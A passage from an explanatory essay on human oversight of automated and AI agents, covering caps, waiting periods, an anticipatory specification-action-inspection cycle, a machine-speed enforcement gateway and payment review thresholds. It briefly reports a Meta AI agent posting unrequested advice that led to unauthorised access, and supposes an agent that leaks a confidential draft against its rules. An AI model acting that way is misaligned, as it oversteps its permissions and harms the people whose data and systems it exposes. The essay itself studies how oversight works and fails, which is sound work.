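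A cap on the total can work even faster. Knight Capital's router built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, Knight's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in under a second if it had been connected to it. But neither kind of cap distinguishes a fault from a busy day. Staff who keep hitting the limit during ordinary work will want to raise it, and a fault that wastes $500 an hour may never reach it.

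A waiting period sets a minimum time between a request and its effect. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or the police. The delay is useful because the customer may have information that the bank's software lacks, such as the fact that an invoice didn't come from her builder.

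Some waiting periods help even when nobody reviews the decision. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared US states as their laws changed and estimated that making handgun buyers wait reduced gun homicides by about 17%. States that change their gun laws may differ in other ways, so the exact figure is uncertain. But an effect is plausible, because an angry person may calm down in a few days.

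A delay in an automated system helps only if new information arrives or someone uses the time. Otherwise, a payment program that has the wrong account number on Monday will still have it on Thursday. Even people who use the time may defer to the machine. The doctors listening to heart sounds did so even though they could replay the sounds as often as they wanted and half of them had recorded their own answer first. A delay is more likely to work if it comes with a task that produces independent information, such as telephoning the customer before releasing the money.

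### Deciding before the system acts

Baum and colleagues explain how anticipatory oversight would work for the research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. This "secretary agent" deals with dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. Approving every action would put the research leader back to handling her own mail, but if she looked only at overall results, she could miss harm that builds up gradually. Baum and colleagues propose a repeating cycle with three phases.

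1. **Specification.** She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must ask her. It might have to ask when it is uncertain, when a situation is new or when the stakes are high.
2. **Action.** The agent works alone on those terms. Its training should make it inclined to follow them, and separate software blocks forbidden actions and calls her when a trigger applies.
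3. **Inspection.** She examines what the agent did, looks for anything her instructions missed, and revises them.

In their main example, the agent declines meetings for a week, each time for a good reason, such as short notice or a full calendar. But most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask late. Its user would reject this pattern, though no single refusal looks wrong. She may never have written down that students matter more than journalists, because an experienced human assistant would have known this or asked.

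Inspection reveals the pattern, but it takes skill as well as time. At 40 messages an hour, the agent handles 1,600 in a working week. If she spends an hour on inspection, she has just over two seconds for each message, which is too little to read them one by one. A table showing that the agent had declined 24 of 30 requests from students and 12 of 60 from journalists would reveal the problem in a minute, but someone must first think to sort the requests by sender. If she inspects weekly, a mistake may do harm for a week before she corrects it, so anything that could cause serious harm sooner needs a trigger that alerts her.

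The cycle also requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that a person can use, and apply her revisions promptly. A million correct justifications would fail the second requirement if nobody could read them. Baum and colleagues suspect that current systems lack these capabilities, and they conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents that can't be overseen effectively without them.

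### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the research leader does all of this conscientiously, and the agent still exposes a colleague's confidential draft without any warning signs. She didn't know it would happen and couldn't have stopped it, so by Matthias's principle she isn't responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that she is answerable anyway, meaning she owes her colleague an explanation even if nobody should blame her.

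The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people can answer for something only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, accepts this but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The leader had no opportunity to respond when the agent exposed the draft, but she had one earlier, when she wrote and revised the agent's instructions. Taking precautions against leaks is a way of responding to the reasons against them. She is answerable because she had that earlier opportunity, and she remains answerable even though she used it well.

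When her colleague asks for an explanation, she may be able to justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong. Or she may have an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she couldn't reasonably have known about. She can be blamed only if she has neither. The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer, but she still owes a full explanation, because two parties can each owe one for the same event.

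This is a reasonable account of what people already expect. A surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless operation still has to talk to the family. Under this account, someone must give an explanation, but it may not be informative. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the draft, the colleague may get only an apology and a new rule. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They also acknowledge that an employer may dictate much of the instructions, so an employee could end up answering for choices she didn't make.

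They name four ways the cycle can fail, which the table applies to the secretary agent.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never says that students take priority | The leader |
| Translation | The system reduces "protect unpublished work" to a ban on attaching files named "draft" | The supplier |
| Compliance | The agent has the right rule and forwards the manuscript anyway | The supplier |
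| Inspection | She signs the weekly report unread, or nobody could make sense of it | The leader if she didn't read it, the supplier if it was unreadable |

People can also approve rules as carelessly as single actions. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" to get rid of permission prompts has set a rule in advance, and a careless rule does more damage than a careless approval because it covers every later case. But people can test a rule before it applies to anyone. The leader could run a draft of her instructions on last month's messages and see which replies would change. An organisation can also find an hour for one rule more easily than an hour for each of 1,600 messages.

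Even carefully written instructions can create an illusion of control if inspections become a formality. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their design makes it easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. An auditor could ask whether any inspection in the past year had changed the instructions, and whether the agent had then behaved differently. If nothing had changed, that would suggest oversight theatre, because instructions for work as varied as a research leader's correspondence are unlikely to be perfect from the start.

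### Machines that enforce human rules

Anticipatory oversight needs a way to enforce the limits when nobody is watching. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a gateway between a company's AI systems and its data and tools. The gateway would permit, modify or deny each action, or escalate it to a person, with a target of 100 milliseconds for standard cases. For example, it might remove personal details from a request before an outside AI model received it. People would write the rules, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception.

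One argument for speed comes from computer security, where one report describes intruders using AI to move from one machine to others in 27 seconds. A person can't notice an alert, work out what it means and cut off access in that time, so waiting for human judgment gives the intruders time to spread.

Nobody has built the system, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi tested it only on paper, by applying it to three past incidents. In one, an AI agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum and set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they weren't authorised to see. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi estimate that the gateway would have intercepted the post in under a second. But their estimate assumes that someone had already defined the agent's permitted actions narrowly enough to exclude posting advice, and the need for that restriction may be obvious only after an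 incident.

The proposal's timetable may be its most useful part for human agency. For three months, the system would only observe. For the next three, it would record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, so people could see a rule's effects before they harmed anyone. A more worrying part is that machine learning would recommend changes to the rules, making them a system that "evolves continuously". If people approved these recommendations as readily as users approve a coding agent's commands, they would no longer really be setting the rules.

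Acting first and asking a person afterwards suits emergencies only if the automatic action is safe. Disconnecting an office laptop may interrupt its owner's work for an afternoon, and someone can reconnect it, but disconnecting a computer that dispenses drugs in a hospital could harm patients within minutes. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of action, what should happen if nobody answers in time. They can usually take their time over that decision and consult people who know the hospital.

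### Ten thousand payments a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day for a large company, which holds every payment above $10,000 until a person has checked it. If 40 payments a day are above that limit and each check takes six minutes, one reviewer can do them all in four hours. Checking every payment would take 1,000 hours a day, the work of 125 full-time reviewers.

If the 40 large payments average $25,000 and the other 9,960 average $200, she reviews 0.4% of the payments but a third of the money. She has enough time to open an invoice or call a supplier. She is busy for only half of an eight-hour day, so the simple queue from earlier implies that a held payment would clear in about 12 minutes on average.

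The reviewer never sees the other 9,960 payments, which total about $2 million a day. If a fault adds $4 to each of them, the company loses almost $40,000 a day without triggering a review. A dishonest supplier who knows the threshold can split a $36,000 bill into four bills of $9,000. A second rule that adds up payments to the same supplier can catch this, but only if someone at the company thinks to add it.

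Random checks help find faults that nobody has thought of. Examining ten randomly chosen small payments a day would take her another hour. A fault that affects 5% of small payments would have about a 40% chance of appearing in her sample on any one day, and a 92% chance within five days. If it affects only one in 1,000, the chance within five days is about 5%. Small, rare mistakes will mostly go unseen unless the people who lose money can complain to someone.

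The arrangement can also weaken without anyone intending it. If business grows until 75 payments a day cross the threshold, she needs seven and a half hours to review them, and the average wait rises to more than an hour and a half. The easiest remedy is to raise the threshold until she has 40 payments a day again. If the company does this every time it grows, at 100,000 payments a day she will see one in 2,500, although her job will feel the same.

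### How much agency each design leaves

A gate gives a person the most control over a particular case, because the action can't happen without her approval. She usually has no say over which cases reach her or what the machine proposes, and the machine decides everything between the gates.

A circuit breaker leaves people the least control at the moment it acts. The exchange's computers triggered the E-mini halt, and a rule had already set its length at five seconds. But a breaker can preserve later choices by preventing a firm from losing all its money in a minute, which would leave it with few options. Longer waiting periods can give people real control if they can use the time to learn something relevant and have the power to cancel the action.

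Anticipatory oversight gives people the most control over goals. The research leader can decide that students come first, and the agent should then apply that to requests she never sees. But she gives up judgment in individual cases, so the design is a poor fit for decisions where someone deserves a hearing. Automated enforcement divides control unequally. The people who write the payment rules influence all 10,000 payments, while the reviewer influences 40. A supplier whose small payment goes wrong has no influence unless the company gives him a way to reach a person.

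The designs work better together because they cover different failures. The payments company could cap the total per hour, hold large payments at a gate, review a sample of the small ones, and spend a day each month revising the rules. The gate and the sample would take about 100 hours of human time a month, and the revision would take eight. Those eight hours would probably affect more payments than the other hundred, so a company that wants people to keep control should protect the revision time first. It is also the easiest to cancel, because canceling it doesn't delay any payments.
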